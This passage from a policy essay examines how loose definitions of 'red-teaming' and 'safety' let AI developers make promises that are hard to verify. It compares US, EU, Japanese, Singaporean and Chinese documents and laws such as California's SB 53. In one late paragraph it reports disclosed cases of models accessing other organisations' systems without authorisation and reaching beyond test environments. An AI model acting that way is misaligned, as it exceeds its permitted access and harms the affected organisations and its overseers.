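In the basic model, *U* covers only the people who adopt the technology. If a chatbot helps a poisoner, the victim may never have used it. A customer who knew that the developer's tests were weak might buy the product anyway because it was cheap and wrote good letters. Lerner and Tirole found that regulation can't improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards, and that partial regulation makes society worse off for attractive ones. Those findings are a poor argument for leaving AI safety definitions to the market, because much of the harm may fall on people who don't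 use the product.

Rejections can stay hidden too. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) describes how a seller may first try a demanding certifier that doesn't reveal failures and, if rejected, go to an easier one. Suppose 100 products are for sale and half of them are excellent. Fifty sellers, 25 of them with excellent products, go straight to the easy certifier. The other 50 try the demanding one, which passes their 25 excellent products and rejects the rest. The 25 rejected sellers then get the easy certificate, so 75 products now carry it and only 25 of those are excellent. Because buyers can't tell which products failed elsewhere, their chance of getting an excellent one with the easy certificate falls from a half to a third.

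Farhi and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission as saying in 2008 that a company that disliked a proposed credit rating could pay the rating agency a "break-up fee", and the agency might never publish the rating. An AI developer could similarly hire a demanding auditor, read the draft report and replace the auditor with a more lenient one. Requiring developers to name every auditor they have engaged, including any they dismissed, would make this harder to hide.

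### What one promise can mean

The promise "we red-team our models for safety before release" can be tested against the documents that define red-teaming. The exercises below are invented. The least demanding ones rely on a literal reading of the definitions, which isn't always what the drafters intended.

| Definition | Least work that arguably fits | Demanding work that fits |
|---|---|---|
| US security glossary | Staff spend a day on a mock attack on the developer's network, which reveals little about the model | A group imitates a foreign intelligence service for months and tries to steal the weights |
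| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | A script sends 500 rude questions to an early version overnight | A dedicated team attacks the system and looks for harmful outputs, unforeseen behaviour and misuse |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Ten volunteers spend an afternoon looking for wrong answers | Outside specialists attack the finished product for weeks, and a large group of ordinary users tests it as well |
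| EU Code of Practice | In-house staff with "adequate" time test for the four listed risks, without outsiders if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed | Independent teams with extensive access repeat the work, and the developer reports the results to the AI Office |
| Japan's guide | A small internal team briefly attacks a chatbot and writes a report | Insiders and outsiders cover security, fairness and privacy, and the developer fixes what they find |
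| Singapore's framework | A few employees pose as hostile users for an hour | Specialists and users from several countries try to cause failures of safety, security and cultural sensitivity |

The developer can also choose what "safety" covers. It could look for harm to people, property and the environment (Guide 51), the four risks in the Code of Practice, or the 31 risks in China's GB/T 45654. GB/T 45654 isn't in the table because it doesn't require a team of attackers.

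A developer can take its definition of "red-team" from one document and its definition of "safety" from another. Six meanings of the first and three of the second make 18 combinations, although some make little sense. "Our models" might mean every model or only the most important ones, and it might exclude the finished product, which can read email and spend money. "Before release" probably means before the public gets access, but the developer's own staff may have used the model for months by then.

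An exercise in which ten volunteers work for three hours fits NIST's profile, and so does one in which twelve specialists work 40 hours a week for six weeks. The first takes 30 hours of work and the second takes 2,880, or 96 times as many. A developer could therefore cite the profile in its promise and tell customers almost nothing about how much effort went into the exercise.

Developers' freedom to choose a reading comes mostly from loose wording within each document, and less from the number of documents. If every standards body adopted NIST's definition, a developer could still choose between an afternoon of testing and six weeks of it. Naming a document narrows that choice only if the document sets a minimum or requires developers to disclose what they did.

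### Evidence from developers

Developers' published documents differ widely, as the comparison of OpenAI's and xAI's reports on red-teaming showed. California's legislature noted in *SB 53* (2025) that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". None of this shows why the reports differ. A company may leave out a test because it didn't run it, because it considers the details dangerous, or because it never thought customers would ask.

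The term "safety case" is a clearer example of a changed meaning. Engineers use it for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Society or a regulator first sets a target, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, criticise a passage in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in which the safety case instead helps to set the target. The passage refers to a "robustness target" that is "set based on a safety case".

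That difference matters in practice because a company that sets its own target while writing the argument can choose one it already knows it can meet. But DeepMind published the wording, and outsiders could object to it, as Khlaaf and West did, so it is evidence of a redefinition rather than a hidden choice.

The reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, may soon be the best source for comparing companies' practices. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the framework, in which companies voluntarily describe how they follow a code of conduct for advanced AI. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) draws on 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026, after they had submitted 25 in 2025. The framework has seven themes, with evaluation under the one on identifying risks and information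 security under the one on managing them. No theme has "safety" in its title, so readers have to gather a company's approach to safety from several places.

The 2026 version combines tick-boxes with written descriptions for several questions, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out. This is a sensible way to expose differences in meaning. If two companies tick the same box, their descriptions can show that one faced a month of outside attacks while the other ran an automated script.

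The scheme can't show whether companies choose definitions for convenience. Companies decide whether to take part and what to write, and those with the weakest practices have the least reason to volunteer. The 31 organisations also come from across the AI industry, so they aren't a sample of the leading developers. The OECD plans a fuller analysis of the reports it receives by 15 January 2027, which would be especially useful if it compared what companies that ticked the same boxes had done.

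There is better evidence that interested parties try to influence definitions while a law is being written. A California State Assembly analysis lists changes made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". The changes dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, narrowed various definitions, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. This was ordinary lawmaking, done in public, and some of the changes may have improved the law. But for anyone worried about developers choosing convenient meanings, the drafting of laws deserves at least as much attention as the wording of system cards.

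### How much choice the laws leave

The four conditions apply to very different degrees under the main laws and agreements.

| Rule or promise | Does it name a defining document? | Can the amount of work differ? | What can outsiders see? | Who can decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own promise | Only if the company chooses to | Yes | Whatever the company publishes | A court, or an authority that acts against deceptive advertising |
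| California's SB 53 | No | Yes | A published framework and summaries of risk assessments | The attorney general and the courts |
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | The Code of Practice, which is voluntary | Yes, because developers set their own risk limits | The AI Office sees the full reports; the public may see a summary | The AI Office |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Harmonised standards, once the Commission cites them | Less, though providers still judge acceptable risk | Instructions that state the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Authorities, which can rebut the presumption of conformity |
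| White House accord | None reported | Yes | No duty to publish among the dated commitments | Each company, its board and the auditor it hires |

SB 53 was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law's provisions on frameworks don't name a standard or mention red-teaming.

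The word "approaches" makes this a weak requirement. A developer could arguably satisfy it by writing that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and decided not to follow it. The official summary from the Governor of California (2025) is worded more strongly than the law, because it refers to a description of how the company "has incorporated" the standards. Someone who read only the summary could reasonably think that every large developer had to adopt some of them.

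The California Legislature didn't define "safety" either, but its definition of a "critical safety incident" is very narrow. If thieves copy a model's weights, as in case (b), the theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to report such a theft within five days whether or not anyone has been hurt. If a jailbroken chatbot gives someone poison instructions, as in case (c), the harm counts if a "catastrophic risk" has materialised. That term covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The car in the fog, case (a), would almost certainly fall outside the California law. A developer could therefore comply with that law without checking whether its chatbot encourages self-harm.

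SB 53 lets outsiders see much more of what companies do. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If it makes a material change to its framework, such as replacing "six weeks of outside red-teaming" with "appropriate testing" after a bad result, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

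The legal duty to comply with their own frameworks gives developers a reason to write them vaguely, although customers and journalists can criticise them for it. A developer that promises six weeks of attacks by outsiders breaks the law if it stops after five, but it could hardly break a promise of "appropriate red-teaming".

SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose the developer with the overnight script claimed to have "red-teamed" its model for such risks. It could cite a US president's executive order that once defined the word broadly enough to cover the script. The attorney general could reply that asking 500 rude questions doesn't test for risks involving nerve agents, so the statement was misleading under any definition. The attorney general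 would probably have the better argument, but the case would be far simpler if the law had defined the term.

New York and Illinois have followed California. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

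Audits should make it harder for developers to hide which definition they used, because auditors can ask for the test records. They help less when the definition itself is weak. If auditors can only check whether a company followed its own framework, they would have to pass a developer that promised one afternoon of red-teaming and carried it out. To change that, lawmakers would have to set minimum tests or let auditors reject inadequate definitions.

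All four conditions come closest to holding under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the rest. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

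The accord does specify some of what safety covers. It mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and requires companies to make sure their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

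Although "minimum" suggests a standard common to all the companies, "internal" suggests that each writes its own. If so, six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and none of its dated commitments is to publish their findings. A company could also switch to a less demanding auditor, as sellers do in Farhi and colleagues' model. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they adopt a shared standard and publish it, the accord could become much more informative.

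### The charge that developers rewrote "safety"

Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have engaged in "safety revisionism", keeping the respected terms of safety engineering but giving them weaker meanings. They are mainly concerned about military systems and critical infrastructure. An official who sees "safety case" or "red-teaming" in a supplier's documents may assume that the supplier has followed established practice and approve a system with only "a veneer of safety".

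Khlaaf and West start from the work of Chauncey Starr, who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr separated measuring a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. In his view, engineers can estimate how many people a reactor might kill, but in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how many deaths are tolerable. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and West object that no democratic process has set such a limit for AI, so developers have set their own.

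Khlaaf and West also object to developers' claims that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", because these include no number and don't define "catastrophe". They contrast such claims with the four "safety integrity levels" that engineers can assign to a safety function according to how often it fails when needed. At the lowest level, the function fails 1% to 10% of the time, and at the highest, 0.001% to 0.01%.

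Khlaaf and West criticize red-teaming on similar grounds. They write that in AI it has come to mean probing a general model for harmful outputs, whereas safety engineers would test a specific system at the limits of its intended use. They compare AI red-teaming with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, rather than a "generic" vehicle.

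They are right that someone other than the developer should help decide how much risk is tolerable. Even the EU's Code of Practice leaves that decision largely to companies. The complaint about missing numbers is also fair for many claims.

The engineers' numbers are hard to apply to attacks, though. In the 2025 competition that Vassilev cited, about 3.3% of the attacks on AI agents succeeded. As a failure rate, that would fall within the lowest safety integrity level. Yet attackers could break nearly every agent within 100 tries, because they could keep trying until something worked. Quoting the 3.3% in safety engineering terms would therefore make a developer's claim more misleading, even though it would sound more rigorous.

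Part of the argument is also out of date. In April 2025, Khlaaf and West dismissed concern about models acting autonomously as speculative. By September 2026, as Mascellino reports, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment. Developers who stretched "safety" to include loss of control were therefore adding a real hazard.

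Some of the new definitions, such as a "safety case" without an outside target, reduce developers' work. Others increase it, because a developer that includes weapons and loss of control has more to test than one that checks only for malfunctions in a defined setting. Khlaaf and West leave the question of motive open, writing that the changes may have weakened safety principles "purposely or inadvertently". Their evidence better supports the claim that developers benefit from some redefinitions than the claim that developers made them for that reason.

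### Three replies

A good explanation for the different definitions of red-teaming is that they serve different purposes. A bank checking whether thieves could get into its computers needs a simulated attack on the organisation. A Singaporean regulator checking whether a chatbot insults Malays needs people who would recognise the insult. Forcing both into one definition would make at least one of the tests worse. That doesn't excuse a developer for using the term without saying which purpose it has in mind, which would take only a sentence.

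Companies selling worldwide may follow the strictest rule where the rules differ only in degree, since running one set of tests is cheaper than running five. If one country required 100 hours of red-teaming and another 200, a developer could do 200 and satisfy both. But many of the requirements differ in kind. A developer that meets the Chinese standard has checked for harm to the national image and may not have tested for loss of control, while one that follows the EU's Code has done roughly the opposite. Because no single rule is the strictest, a developer would have to combine them, and it could avoid that by selling different versions in different places. The argument also applies only to binding rules, because a strict foreign law doesn't make a voluntary promise stricter.

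A developer can make a promise clear by defining its terms. It could write: "By red-teaming we mean at least 200 hours of attacks on the finished product by people who don't work for us. By safety we mean that it doesn't help anyone make chemical weapons." No standards body has to agree to these definitions. Customers can see what they are getting and compare it with what a competitor offers, and if the developer puts the promise in its SB 53 framework, California can enforce it.

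A company that writes its own definitions can still choose ones that are easy to meet, and it may put the details in an appendix that few people read while advertising the product as "safe". Following Guide 51's advice against using "safe" as a label would help.
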